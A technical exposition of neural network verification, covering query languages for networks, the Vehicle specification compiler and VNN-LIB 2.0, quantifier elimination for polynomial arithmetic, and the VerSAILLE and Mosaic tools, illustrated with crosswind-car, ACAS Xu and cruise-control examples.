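Formulas about a network can also be treated as database queries. *Query Languages for Neural Networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2025) compares two languages for writing such queries. The black-box language is first-order logic over the reals with a symbol F for the function the network computes. It can quantify over all real inputs but cannot refer to individual neurons. The white-box language, FO(SUM), treats the network as a weighted graph. It quantifies only over neurons and can add up weights, much as the database language SQL can add up a column.

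One black-box query asks for the smallest change that would get a rejected loan application a accepted:

F(x) ≥ 0.9 ∧ ∀y (F(y) ≥ 0.9 ⇒ d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a)).

Here d is a distance. Grohe and colleagues write F(x) > 0.9, but no x satisfies the query with that strict inequality, because F is continuous and some point slightly closer to a always has an output above 0.9 too. Another query is whether the output of a one-input network falls without limit as its input grows, written as ∀u ∃v ∀x (x > v ⇒ F(x) < u), which alternates quantifiers twice.

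Neither language can express everything that the other can. Only FO(SUM) can express whether removing a neuron would change the output on a given input or, for networks of a fixed depth, whether the integral of F from 0 to 1 is zero. To show that the black-box language cannot express the integral query, Grohe and colleagues use functions with equally large positive and negative spikes. The integral is zero exactly when there are as many positive spikes as negative ones, and first-order formulas cannot compare such counts.

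FO(SUM), however, cannot even express F(0) = 0 for networks of unknown depth. Its formulas detect only local patterns in the graph, and one can insert long chains of neurons into a network without changing its function.

When the network's depth and number of inputs are fixed, FO(SUM) can express every linear black-box query, regardless of how its quantifiers alternate. Grohe and colleagues summarize this as "SQL can verify neural networks." Their proof divides the space of the formula's variables into finitely many cells, so that the quantifier-free part is either true everywhere or false everywhere on each cell. It then removes a "there exists" by projecting the true cells down by one dimension, and a "for all" by projecting the false cells and taking the complement.

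Evaluating a fixed FO(SUM) formula takes time polynomial in the size of the network. Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, shows that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can evaluate such a formula. This is consistent with the hardness results, which let the number of inputs or layers grow. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*, add recursion so that queries can handle networks of any depth. They also prove that deciding whether a deep network with a single input ever gives a nonzero output is NP-complete. That query needs only one "there exists", yet it is harder than surjectivity for the same networks, which takes two evaluations to decide.

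### Why verifiers accept only existential queries

Mainstream verifiers take quantifier-free conditions and treat every variable as existential, and the specification language Vehicle rejects properties that mix quantifiers. Properties that don't mix quantifiers cover most of what users ask for, including robustness, fairness and equivalence. When one of these properties fails, the solver returns an input that anyone can run through the network. Surjectivity does mix quantifiers, because it requires that for every output there exists an input that produces it. A counterexample is an output that no input produces, which running the network cannot confirm.

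The methods that make verifiers fast can prove that no input gives a bad output, but not that some input gives a required one. Bound propagation, for example, encloses the possible outputs in a larger set, which may include outputs the network never produces. The second kind of proof needs a set containing only outputs the network can reach.

General-purpose solvers such as Z3 accept linear formulas with mixed quantifiers, but in 2017 Z3 failed even on the easy existential queries about ACAS Xu.

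Several useful specifications are lost as a result. A lender might want to guarantee that every rejected applicant could be accepted after changing only certain features, such as savings or the size of the loan:

∀x (N(x) < 0.9 ⇒ ∃x′ (Reachable(x, x′) ∧ N(x′) ≥ 0.9)),

where Reachable is a linear condition on the permitted changes. If a network predicts how a machine responds to commands, an engineer might similarly ask whether every state has a command that keeps the machine safe.

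Some of these specifications need only existential queries. A verifier can approximate the smallest change that would get one applicant accepted by binary search on r, checking at each step whether an accepted input lies within distance r of the applicant's. To prove a ∀∃ property, the user can supply a function g that chooses the witness, such as a second ReLU network that proposes a changed application for each applicant. The verifier then checks that g(x) is reachable and accepted for every rejected x, which needs only "for all". If the check fails, the property may still hold, because a different g might pass.

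## Vehicle: compiling a specification into solver queries

People rarely write a specification in a form that a verifier accepts. Someone has to negate it, convert its units into the numbers the network receives, and split it into cases, and a mistake in any step can make the verifier's answer worthless. Vehicle is a specification language whose compiler does this work. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Vehicle* with the example of a neural network that keeps a car on a windy road. This section follows a second paper, also titled *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025), which restates the example in metres.

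### A car in a crosswind

The road is 6 metres wide, so the car is on it as long as it is within 3 metres of the centre line. At each time step, the wind speed changes by at most 1 metre per step, and a sensor measures the car's position with an error of at most 0.25 metres. The controller receives the current reading p and the previous reading q, and returns a change y in the car's sideways velocity.

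The car should never leave the road, however long the drive. Daggitt and colleagues prove this by induction in the proof assistant Agda, assuming that the controller has one property: if p and q are both between −3.25 and 3.25, then

−1.25 < y + 2p − q < 1.25.

The 1.25 comes from the car's projected position, which is its current position plus its velocity and the wind speed. This is where the car will be one step later if the wind does not change. If the projected position is within 2 metres of the centre, the car stays on the road, because the wind can shift it by at most 1 metre more, and the next reading is within 3.25 metres. The new projected position is y plus twice the new position minus the old one. Replacing the true positions with sensor readings gives y + 2p − q, with an error of at most 2 · 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. Since 1.25 + 0.75 = 2, the new projected position is again within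 2 metres.

The induction reduces a claim about drives of any length to a property of a single pass through the network, which has three layers and more than 20,000 neurons.

### From the property to two queries

The network expects inputs between 0 and 1, so the car's software converts each reading from metres by adding 4 and dividing by 8. The Vehicle specification defines this conversion, the safe inputs and the safe outputs, and then states the property in one line:

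safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x

Here x is the pair of readings. The specification gives only the type of the network, and the network itself comes from a separate file in ONNX, a common format for trained models. After inserting all the definitions and writing N for the network, the compiler has

∀p ∀q ((−3.25 ≤ p ≤ 3.25 ∧ −3.25 ≤ q ≤ 3.25) ⇒ −1.25 < N((p + 4)/8, (q + 4)/8) + 2p − q < 1.25).

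**Quantifiers.** The property contains only "for all", so the compiler negates it and records that a solution will refute the property. It would leave a property with only "there exists" as it is, and a solution would then prove it. With N(…) as an abbreviation, the negation is

∃p ∃q (−3.25 ≤ p ≤ 3.25 ∧ −3.25 ≤ q ≤ 3.25 ∧ (N(…) + 2p − q ≤ −1.25 ∨ N(…) + 2p − q ≥ 1.25)).

**"If" expressions.** The car's specification has none, so this pass leaves the formula unchanged. But suppose the upper limit were 1.25 when p ≥ 0 and 1 otherwise. A user could write

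N(…) + 2p − q < (if p ≥ 0 then 1.25 else 1).

Vehicle moves the "if" out of the comparison, so that it chooses between two comparisons instead of two numbers, and then rewrites it with "and" and "or":

(p ≥ 0 ∧ N(…) + 2p − q < 1.25) ∨ (p < 0 ∧ N(…) + 2p − q < 1).

A comparison of two numbers can also contain a quantifier, in the condition of an "if". *Efficient compilation of expressive problem space specifications to neural network solvers* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) gives the example 0.5 ≤ (if ∀a f(a) ≥ 1 then 0 else 1), which is true exactly when some a gives f(a) < 1.

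**Network applications.** Verifiers work with variables for a network's inputs and outputs. Vehicle introduces x₀ and x₁ for the inputs and y₀ for the output, adds equations for the inputs, and writes y₀ in place of N(…):

∃p ∃q ∃x₀ ∃x₁ (−3.25 ≤ p ≤ 3.25 ∧ −3.25 ≤ q ≤ 3.25 ∧ x₀ = (p + 4)/8 ∧ x₁ = (q + 4)/8 ∧ (y₀ + 2p − q ≤ −1.25 ∨ y₀ + 2p − q ≥ 1.25)).

The verifier itself adds the condition y₀ = N(x₀, x₁) from the ONNX file. N occurs twice in the negated property, but with the same inputs, so one set of variables is enough. A second set would make the verifier analyse a second copy of the network. Repeated applications are not always obvious, because f(a) and f(b) are the same if another condition requires a = b. The 2024 algorithm therefore checks for repeats only after solving for the user's variables.

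**The user's variables.** The two new equations give p = 8x₀ − 4 and q = 8x₁ − 4. Substituting these removes p and q:

∃x₀ ∃x₁ (0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625 ∧ 0.09375 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.90625 ∧ (y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75 ∨ y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25)).

Sometimes there are too few equations to eliminate all of the specification's variables by substitution. If a specification applies a network to a + b, where a and b are each between 0 and 1, the only equation is x = a + b, where x is the network's input. Substituting x − b for a removes a, and Fourier–Motzkin elimination then removes b, which leaves 0 ≤ x ≤ 2.

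**Disjunctive normal form.** A formula is in disjunctive normal form if it is an "or" of parts that each join simple conditions with "and". Here the compiler only has to copy the bounds into both sides of the "or". Each side then becomes a separate query:

- 0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625, 0.09375 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.90625, y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75
- 0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625, 0.09375 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.90625, y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25

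The property holds exactly when neither query has a solution. In the 2022 version, where the network took its readings directly in metres, the verifier Marabou proved this in about 20 seconds on a laptop. The 2022 compiler converted the formula to disjunctive normal form before it introduced the network variables, whereas the newer algorithm interleaves the passes and postpones splitting where it can.

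### Why the queries give the right answer

The two queries are equisatisfiable with the negated property, meaning at least one of them has a solution exactly when the negated property does. They are not strictly equivalent to it because they contain different variables.

Removing an "if" and converting to disjunctive normal form do not change which values satisfy a formula. Introducing network variables adds unknowns, but the equations determine x₀ and x₁ from p and q, and the network determines y₀. Each solution of the old formula therefore extends to exactly one solution of the new one. The eliminated p and q can be recovered from any solution of the final queries as p = 8x₀ − 4 and q = 8x₁ − 4. Fourier–Motzkin elimination likewise keeps an assignment to the remaining variables exactly when some value of the removed variable extends it to a solution.

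This also lets Vehicle translate counterexamples back into the user's terms. If the verifier returned x₀ = 0.75 and x₁ = 0.625, Vehicle would report readings of 2 metres and 1 metre. For these readings, y has to lie between −4.25 and −1.75, and an engineer can run the network on them to confirm that y falls outside this range.

The order of the passes matters because the equations for the inputs must stay outside the scope of any "not". If a compiler replaced the network in ∀p N(p) ≥ 0 with an input variable x and an output variable y before negating the property, it would get x = p ∧ y ≥ 0, whose negation is x ≠ p ∨ y < 0. Any x different from p satisfies this, so the compiler would report a counterexample for every network.

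By 2025, Daggitt and colleagues had proved in Agda that the translation from Vehicle's core language to queries is sound. The proof is for real numbers, and the 2024 paper notes that several compiler passes are unsound for floating-point arithmetic.

### What the compiler rejects

Vehicle reports an error if a specification leads to non-linear constraints or nests a "for all" inside a "there exists" or vice versa. The following examples, most adapted from the 2024 paper, use a network f with one input and one output.

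| Specification | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ∀a f(2a + 1) ≥ 0 | Accepted | The equation x = 2a + 1 gives a = (x − 1)/2 |
| ∀a f(a·a·a) ≥ 0 | Rejected | The equation x = a·a·a is not linear |
| ∀a ∃b f(b) = a | Rejected | The quantifiers alternate |
| (∀a f(a) > 0) ∨ (∃b f(b) < −5) | Accepted | Neither quantifier is inside the other's scope |
| f(h(0)) = 0 for every function h | Rejected | The quantifier ranges over functions, not numbers |

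The 2022 compiler rejected any property that used both quantifiers, so it would have rejected the fourth example. The newer one compiles each side separately, runs the queries and combines the answers.

Some rejected specifications have an equivalent form that Vehicle would accept. Every real number is the cube of some real number, so the second example is equivalent to ∀x f(x) ≥ 0. Vehicle does not search for such reformulations.

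With these restrictions, every pass keeps linear conditions linear. Neither substituting the solution of a linear equation nor Fourier–Motzkin elimination can create a product of two variables. For a ReLU network, every accepted specification therefore compiles to existential queries in linear real arithmetic, which a complete solver can always decide. If the compiler accepted a·a·a, it would produce a query in polynomial arithmetic, which most verifiers could not process.

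Vehicle applies these checks only to the specification. If the ONNX file contains tanh neurons, the full query involves the exponential function no matter how simple the specification is. Nobody knows whether such queries are decidable in general.

The cause of an error can be hard to find, since some of Vehicle's example specifications are more than 300 lines long. When the compiler finds that a specification is non-linear or alternates quantifiers, it runs its type checker again with rules that track linearity and quantifiers. The type checker produces a derivation showing why the error occurs, and the compiler uses it to generate an explanation for the user.

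### The embedding gap

The bound of 3.25 metres became 0.90625 in the final queries, and the coefficients 2 and −1 became 16 and −8. Someone who knows cars but not the network's input scaling could not tell whether these numbers are right. The 2024 paper gives another example, a network that controls a car's brakes. An engineer might require a braking force below 250 newtons whenever the nearest object is more than 100 metres away. In the network's units, this could become an output below 0.1123 whenever the input is above 0.7514.

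Daggitt and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. It also separates proofs about the network from proofs about the program around it. A proof assistant can reason about wind, positions and velocities, but it cannot handle a network with thousands of neurons. That takes a verifier, which cannot analyse the surrounding program. Vehicle connects the two by taking the property in physical units and automatically translating it into the form the verifier needs.

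This works for the car because the conversion is affine. Its inverse is affine too, and substituting affine expressions into a linear condition gives another linear condition.

Suppose instead that p and q were positive distances and the network received their logarithms. A bound on p alone would still become a bound on x₀, but 2p − q would become 2eˣ⁰ − eˣ¹, which contains two exponentials. Common image preprocessing can also cause problems. Subtracting a fixed mean from each pixel and dividing by a fixed standard deviation is affine, but dividing by the image's own standard deviation is not, because the divisor depends on the input.

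A conversion may also be affine in each of finitely many cases. For example, clipping values to the range from 0 to 1 needs only "if" expressions with linear conditions, so it stays within linear arithmetic but adds cases.

### VNN-LIB, the language of the queries

The compiler has to remove p and q because the standard query format, VNN-LIB, does not allow them. In version 1.0, every variable was an input X or an output Y of a single network. Version 2.0 lets users choose variable names, but each variable must still stand for a value in a declared network. A solution lists only the inputs, since these determine all the other values.

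In version 2.0, the first of the car's two queries looks like this, apart from an opening line with the version number:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.90625))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.90625))
(assert (<= (+ Y[0] (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1])) 2.75))
```

Operators precede their arguments, so the last line means y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75. The numbers in square brackets after "real" are the sizes of the input and output.

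Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard on December 14, 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. It was still current in October 2026, when the VNN-LIB project's latest Python parser targeted it. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and according to *VNN-LIB 2.0*, different solvers had implemented incompatible variants of it.

The new version also lets queries refer to the outputs of hidden neurons. If a query applies one network to two inputs, it can mark both declarations as referring to the same file, so that a solver can reuse bounds from one copy for the other. Vehicle's developers had proposed a similar extension to Marabou's own input format in 2022. Without such an extension, Vehicle could compile a property such as monotonicity, which compares a network's outputs on two inputs, but Marabou could not check the result.

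VNN-LIB 2.0 has no quantifiers, and its grammar allows only "and" and "or" between comparisons, so a tool has to eliminate every "not" beforehand. The grammar permits products of variables, but a particular verifier may not accept them. The standard defines named fragments and a command that a verifier can use to report what it supports.

The format would also allow the car's two queries to be combined into one with an "or" in the last line. But most verifiers do not accept arbitrary combinations of "and" and "or", so tools convert queries to disjunctive normal form.

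### The cost of compiling and of splitting

Daggitt and colleagues report that Vehicle compiles its ACAS Xu specification into 42 queries in 0.470 seconds. For common kinds of specification, compilation time grows linearly, including for networks with more than 1,000 inputs.

Vehicle keeps an image as one vector for as long as possible, because handling every number separately would make compilation slow for large inputs. Suppose a specification applies a network to a + c, where a is an unknown image and c a fixed one. For an image with 10,000 pixels, handling each pixel separately would give 10,000 equations of the same form, each followed by a substitution through the whole formula. Vehicle instead solves the single vector equation x = a + c, where x is the network's input, and makes one substitution.

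The number of queries is a greater concern. The 42 queries for ACAS Xu follow from the logical form of its ten properties:

| Properties | Queries for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5, 9, 10 | 4, one for each advisory that could score better than the required one | 12 |
| 6 | 8, because the permitted directions also form two separate ranges | 8 |
| 7 | 2, one for each strong turn | 2 |
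| 8 | 16 | 16 |

Property 8 allows two advisories, "clear of conflict" and "weak left". In a counterexample, some other score must be at least as low as the score for "clear of conflict", and some other score must be at least as low as the score for "weak left". Each condition is an "or" of four comparisons, so joining them with "and" gives 4 · 4 = 16 combinations.

When conditions that each contain an "or" are joined with "and", their numbers of options generally multiply, whereas joining them with "or" only adds the numbers. For example, if a specification requires each of 20 inputs to be either below −0.1 or above 0.1, converting it to disjunctive normal form produces 2²⁰ queries (more than a million), each containing the whole network.

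The 2024 algorithm avoids part of this growth. When it finds an equation for a user's variable on one side of an "and", it can leave any "or" on the other side intact. It must still split an "or" whose options lead to different equations. For example, in f(a, b) ≥ 5 ∨ g(a + b) ≥ 0, the left side determines both a and b, while the right side determines only their sum. If the verifier requires disjunctive normal form, the remaining "or"s must also be split.

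### Moving the specification into the network

One can avoid the splitting by adding neurons that compute whether the specification holds. The verifier then only has to determine whether a single output can be at least 0 for some input in a given set, which is a reachability problem.

To join conditions with "and", one can use the expression given earlier: a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 both hold exactly when

−ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) ≥ 0.

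For property 8, let a be the largest of the four differences obtained by subtracting each other advisory's score from the score for "clear of conflict", and let b be the same for "weak left". The lowest score wins, so a ≥ 0 means that some other advisory scores at least as well as "clear of conflict". A counterexample is an input where a and b are both at least 0, and the expression above combines these conditions into one output. The larger of two numbers u and v is v + ReLU(u − v), so the largest of four takes three ReLU neurons. Computing a and b therefore takes six neurons, and the "and" takes two more, so eight extra neurons replace the 16 queries if connections can skip layers.

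The car needs only two. Let s = y₀ + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4, which is y + 2p − q in the original units. The property fails if s is at most −1.25 or at least 1.25, that is, if

ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s) − 1.25 ≥ 0.

Since s depends on x₀ and x₁ as well as on the output, the inputs have to be available in the last layer. They are never negative, so a chain of ReLU neurons can pass them through the network unchanged.

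Isac and colleagues prove that, for any quantifier-free linear specification, the number of added neurons grows only in proportion to the specification's length. Others had used similar constructions, but without a general proof. The construction also extends to several networks, for instance to check whether two networks always give the same output.

The problem is still hard after translation. In the worst case, a solver has to consider both cases for each of the eight new neurons, which gives 256 combinations instead of 16. But it can often settle them using bounds, and it does not have to start over on the original 300 neurons for each combination.

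A practical disadvantage of adding neurons is that the verifier no longer receives the network that will run in the aircraft or car. *VNN-LIB 2.0* raises the same objection to merging several networks into one file. If the program that adds the neurons has a bug, the verifier may correctly prove a property of the wrong network. Compiling to separate queries leaves the network file unchanged, but it depends on the compiler producing correct queries.

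### Other compilers and other targets

DNNV, a framework from 2021, takes specifications in a language based on Python. It can also rewrite a network to remove operations that a verifier does not support. Socrates takes specifications as structured text files. It supports probabilistic properties, for example that at most 10% of inputs violate a condition, but users have to describe the network's structure again in the specification.

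CAISAR takes specifications in WhyML, the language of the Why3 program verification platform. Since June 2023, it has been able to write these specifications as VNN-LIB files for the verifiers nnenum and α,β-CROWN, and to translate the network itself into SMT-LIB, the standard input format of general SMT solvers. According to the 2025 Vehicle paper, DNNV and CAISAR mainly aim to make different verifiers interchangeable and do not close the embedding gap.

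Vehicle can also compile a specification into a loss function that measures how badly a network violates the property. Training the network to reduce this loss makes the property more likely to hold but does not guarantee it, so the verifier still has to check the trained network.

Vehicle exports the property to Agda as a statement about an unspecified function, for use in the proof that the car stays on the road. Agda would be too slow to use if it called Marabou every time it checked a file, so Vehicle stores Marabou's result with a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash changes and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has checked the new version. Agda can't check the stored result itself, so Daggitt and colleagues hope to replace it with a proof certificate that Agda can check.

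## An aircraft controller with polynomial safety conditions

A car that approaches an obstacle at speed s and brakes with deceleration B needs a distance of s²/(2B) to stop. This expression squares an unknown, so Vehicle would reject a specification that contains it. The requirement for the car in the crosswind has no squares because it covers only the next time step, and every step has the same length.

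Similar terms arise in aviation. An aircraft with vertical speed v that accelerates upwards at a constant rate a gains vt + at²/2 in height over t seconds. If the speed and the time until an encounter are both unknown, vt is a product of unknowns. Suppose an aircraft in level flight will meet another at the same height in six seconds, and its collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Accelerating at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft reaches that speed after 3.1 seconds and is 111 feet higher at the encounter. This is only 11 feet more than the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision, which aviation rules define as a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and less than 500 feet horizontally.

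The network that gives this advice may still consist of ReLU neurons and have a linear encoding. The products come from the laws of motion, and they turn the query into an existential formula of polynomial real arithmetic.

### Tarski's theorem

In 1930, Alfred Tarski proved that every formula of polynomial real arithmetic is equivalent to one without quantifiers, which an algorithm can compute. If the original formula has no free variables, the result contains only comparisons between constants, such as 0 < 3, which the algorithm can evaluate. Polynomial real arithmetic is therefore decidable.

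Take the formula

∃x (x² + bx + c = 0).

Completing the square turns the equation into (x + b/2)² = (b² − 4c)/4. The square of a real number can be any number from 0 upwards but never a negative one, so a suitable x exists exactly when

b² − 4c ≥ 0.

A second quantifier can be eliminated in the same way. The formula ∀b ∃x (x² + bx + c = 0) becomes ∀b (b² ≥ 4c), and since the smallest value of b² is 0, this is equivalent to c ≤ 0. If x² has an unknown coefficient a, the elimination has to distinguish cases:

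(a ≠ 0 ∧ b² − 4ac ≥ 0) ∨ (a = 0 ∧ (b ≠ 0 ∨ c = 0)).

Elimination only has to determine how many real roots there are and how they are ordered, which depends on the signs of certain polynomials in the coefficients. It therefore works even for polynomials of degree five or higher, where no general formula gives the roots.

### Cylindrical algebraic decomposition

Tarski's algorithm is far too slow to use. In 1975, George Collins published a faster one, cylindrical algebraic decomposition. It divides the space of all variables into finitely many cells. Each polynomial in the formula is either positive, negative or zero throughout a given cell, so testing one point per cell is enough.

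For x² + bx + c, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It removes x. The number of real roots in x can change only where b² − 4c = 0, so it keeps the polynomial b² − 4c.
2. It removes b. The number of real values of b for which b² − 4c = 0 can change only at c = 0, so it keeps c.
3. It divides the c-line into c < 0, c = 0 and c > 0, with test points −1, 0 and 1.
4. It adds b again. For c = −1, b² + 4 is never zero, which leaves one cell. For c = 0 there is a zero at b = 0, which gives three cells. For c = 1 there are zeros at −2 and 2, which give five.
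5. It adds x again and divides the line above each of these nine cells at the roots of x² + bx + c. This produces 35 cells in total.

The algorithm evaluates "there exists x" by checking whether the polynomial is zero in at least one of the cells above a given cell for b and c. This check fails only in the cell around b = 0, c = 1. "For all b, there exists x" therefore holds for c = −1 and c = 0 but not for c = 1, which again gives c ≤ 0.

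With several polynomials, the algorithm also has to record where two of them share a root. Removing a variable can therefore roughly square the number of polynomials and raise their degrees. Repeated squaring makes the running time doubly exponential in the number of variables. If the algorithm took exactly 2 to the power 2ⱽ steps for V variables, it would take 256 steps for three variables and 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion, for six. For some formulas, every such decomposition has doubly exponentially many cells. Other algorithms are doubly exponential only in the number of quantifier alternations, but solvers mostly use variants of Collins's method.

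### Existential formulas

Verification queries need only the quantifier "there exists", which makes them easier to decide. John Canny proved in 1988 that deciding existential polynomial formulas is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. The problem is also NP-hard, since it includes all linear ReLU queries. Hankala and colleagues use the name ∃ℝ for the class of problems that translate into such formulas in polynomial time. The class ∃ℝ lies between NP and PSPACE, but nobody knows whether it equals either.

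Linear queries are in NP because every satisfiable one has a solution short enough to write down. Polynomial formulas can force solutions to be very long. The conditions

x₁ = 2 ∧ x₂ = x₁·x₁ ∧ x₃ = x₂·x₂ ∧ … ∧ x₃₁ = x₃₀·x₃₀

have a single solution, in which x₃₁ has more than a billion binary digits. Some other kind of short certificate might exist, but nobody has found one that works for all satisfiable formulas.

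The problem is difficult even without high degrees or complicated logical structure, because every existential formula can be translated into the question of whether one polynomial of degree at most 4 has a real root. The condition p = 0 ∧ q = 0 becomes p² + q² = 0, p = 0 ∨ q = 0 becomes pq = 0, and p ≥ 0 becomes p = s² with a new variable s. Introducing further variables for intermediate results keeps the degree low.

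### How SMT solvers treat polynomials

Current SMT solvers avoid computing a full decomposition where they can. They use three main methods.

NLSAT, which Z3 uses, assigns real values to the variables one at a time. If no value works for the next variable, it computes a single cell around the values chosen so far and learns a clause, called an explanation, that excludes the whole cell. *More is Less* (2025) describes how to compute these explanations faster by including extra polynomials.

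The solver cvc5 uses cylindrical algebraic coverings, a method that collects intervals in which some constraint fails until these intervals cover the whole line. For x² < 2 ∧ x > 2, the constraint x > 2 fails for x ≤ 2, and x² < 2 fails for x ≥ √2. These two intervals cover every real number, so the constraints have no solution. The constraint x² < 2 also fails for x ≤ −√2, but the proof does not need that interval. *Optimising Cylindrical Algebraic Coverings for use in SMT* (2026) treats the choice of intervals as a set covering problem.

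Incremental linearization, which MathSAT and cvc5 use, replaces each product with a new variable and adds linear constraints on it as needed. Suppose z stands for x² and the linear solver returns x = 3 and z = 5. The method then adds the constraint z ≥ 6x − 9, where z = 6x − 9 is the tangent to the parabola at x = 3. This constraint holds for every real x and rules out the returned values.

These methods can work well with a few variables, but a network adds two variables per neuron. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) gave six tools two polynomial queries about cruise-control networks with two inputs and 256 ReLU neurons. Both queries, one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable, belong to a decidable class, but none of the tools decided either. dReal, cvc5 and MathSAT ran for 12 hours without an answer, Mathematica ran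 out of memory, and Z3 and its variant Z3++ returned "unknown" after 9 to 43 minutes.

The alternative method proposed by Teuber and colleagues solved them in 87 and 124 seconds. Its first part, VerSAILLE, turns a safety proof for a controller model into a polynomial condition on the network. The second, Mosaic, checks that condition mostly with a linear verifier.

### VerSAILLE: from a safe envelope to a query

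VerSAILLE starts from a proof in differential dynamic logic. This logic describes a system as a program that can make arbitrary choices, loop, and change variables according to differential equations. Its formulas can state that a condition holds after every run of such a program. People prove these formulas with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

In the cruise-control example, one car follows another that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between them, v the rate of change of p, and a the rate of change of v. The gap shrinks when v is negative, and the follower is braking when a is positive. The printed model is inconsistent about the sign of a, but its safety conditions follow this convention. The controller sets a new value of a at least once every T seconds, and the strongest braking is a = B. The cars must never collide, so p must stay positive.

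**The envelope.** The proof does not concern a particular controller. It concerns a control envelope, a rule that lists all permitted actions in each state. The car may always brake with full force. It may choose another a if it could still avoid a collision by braking fully T seconds later:

2B(p + Tv + T²a/2) > (v + Ta)².

The left side contains the gap after T seconds, and the right side contains the square of the speed at that time. If the gap stops shrinking before T seconds have passed, its smallest value, p − v²/(2a), must also be positive.

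Safety for a trip of any length follows by induction from the invariant

p > 0 ∧ 2Bp ≥ v²,

which means that full braking would still prevent a collision. If the invariant holds and the controller takes a permitted action, it holds again at the next decision.

A procedure called ModelPlex then converts the envelope into a controller monitor, a quantifier-free formula about the current state and the new action. The formula is true only if the envelope permits that action.

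**The query.** Finally, VerSAILLE asks whether some state satisfies the invariant while the network's action violates the monitor:

invariant ∧ ¬monitor, where a = N(p, v).

Teuber and colleagues set B = 100 and T = 0.1. At p = 5 and v = −25, the invariant holds because 2 · 100 · 5 = 1,000 is more than 625. If the network outputs a = 0, the gap shrinks to 2.5 by the next decision, but stopping then requires a distance of 3.125. The monitor rejects this action because 2 · 100 · 2.5 = 500 is less than 625. It accepts a = 22, since 522 is more than 519.84, but rejects a = 21.

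If the query is unsatisfiable, the network takes only permitted actions whenever the invariant holds. The induction for the envelope then also applies to the network, so the car never collides, however long it drives. Teuber and colleagues formalize this by defining a program in differential dynamic logic that behaves exactly like the network and proving that the envelope permits everything the program does.

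The safety of control loops that run forever is undecidable in general, but here, as in the crosswind example, a person or another tool has already supplied the invariant.

A satisfying assignment shows that the network does something the envelope does not permit, but this need not cause a crash. The envelope may be stricter than necessary, or the system may never reach the state in the assignment. The query covers only the input ranges that the user specifies, such as gaps of up to 100, so the guarantee does not extend to trips that leave these ranges.

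The query is decidable by Tarski's theorem for ReLU networks and others whose activation functions consist of finitely many polynomial pieces. VerSAILLE's soundness proof also covers sigmoid and tanh, but decidability does not follow for them.

### Mosaic: linear queries with an exact check

Mosaic decides polynomial queries about networks with piecewise linear activation functions. It combines a propositional solver, a linear network verifier and an SMT solver for polynomials.

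**Linear approximations.** Mosaic first encloses each polynomial condition between linear ones. With B = 100 and closing speed s = −v, the invariant requires p ≥ s²/200. For speeds between 0 and 100, a simple sufficient condition is

(s ≤ 50 ∧ p ≥ 12.5) ∨ (s > 50 ∧ p ≥ 50).

A necessary condition is that p ≥ 12.5 whenever s > 50. At s = 40 and p = 10, the original condition holds, since 40²/200 is 8, but the sufficient condition does not. The approximation leaves such points undecided. Mosaic keeps the polynomial condition and adds the linear ones as implications, so the new formula is equivalent to the original within the given ranges.

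**Dividing the inputs.** The formula can combine its conditions freely with "and", "or" and "not", but most verifiers take one input region and a list of unsafe output regions. A propositional solver therefore divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions. For each region, Mosaic collects all the unsafe outputs into one query, so the verifier does not analyse the same inputs repeatedly. For example, seven unsafe combinations over three input regions produce three queries instead of seven.

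For one of the aircraft networks described below, 39 trillion assignments of truth values to the linear conditions satisfy the formula's logical structure. Most are arithmetically impossible, for instance because they make h > 6 true and h > 5 false. Mosaic discards impossible assignments early and produces about 19,000 queries.

**Solving the linear queries.** Mosaic drops the polynomial conditions from each query and passes the rest to the verifier nnenum, which finds every input region that contains a counterexample and on which the network is a single affine function. Mosaic can also use verifiers that return only one counterexample at a time. It then computes the region around that counterexample, excludes that region and calls the verifier again.

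**Checking the remainder exactly.** Some of these counterexamples exist only because Mosaic dropped the polynomial conditions. It now restores them and replaces the network with the affine function for the region. Suppose that the network always returns a = 0 when p is between 4 and 6 and v is between −30 and −20. The exact question is whether some p and v in this region satisfy

200p ≥ v² ∧ 200(p + 0.1v) ≤ v².

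They do, for example at p = 5 and v = −25, so this is a real counterexample. If the network also returned a = 0 when p is between 5 and 6 and v is between −5 and 0, the left side of the second inequality would be at least 900 and the right side at most 25, so Mosaic would discard that region.

The only unknowns in a region's formula are the network's inputs, so the formula here has two variables regardless of how many neurons the network has. Solvers for polynomial arithmetic can usually handle a formula with two variables.

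Mosaic is sound because dropping conditions can add false counterexamples but never remove real ones. If the exact check rejects every candidate region, the original query has no solution. Mosaic is complete because a network has finitely many linear pieces and the polynomial question for each piece is decidable.

Teuber and colleagues give a worst-case running time on the order of 2 to the power M + N + 2ᴵ for M conditions, N neurons and I inputs. Applying cylindrical algebraic decomposition to the whole network would give the exponent M + 2ᴺ⁺ᴵ. With 256 neurons and two inputs, these exponents are M + 260 and M + 2²⁵⁸. Even the smaller exponent gives an impractically long running time, but real networks usually have far fewer relevant pieces than in the worst case.

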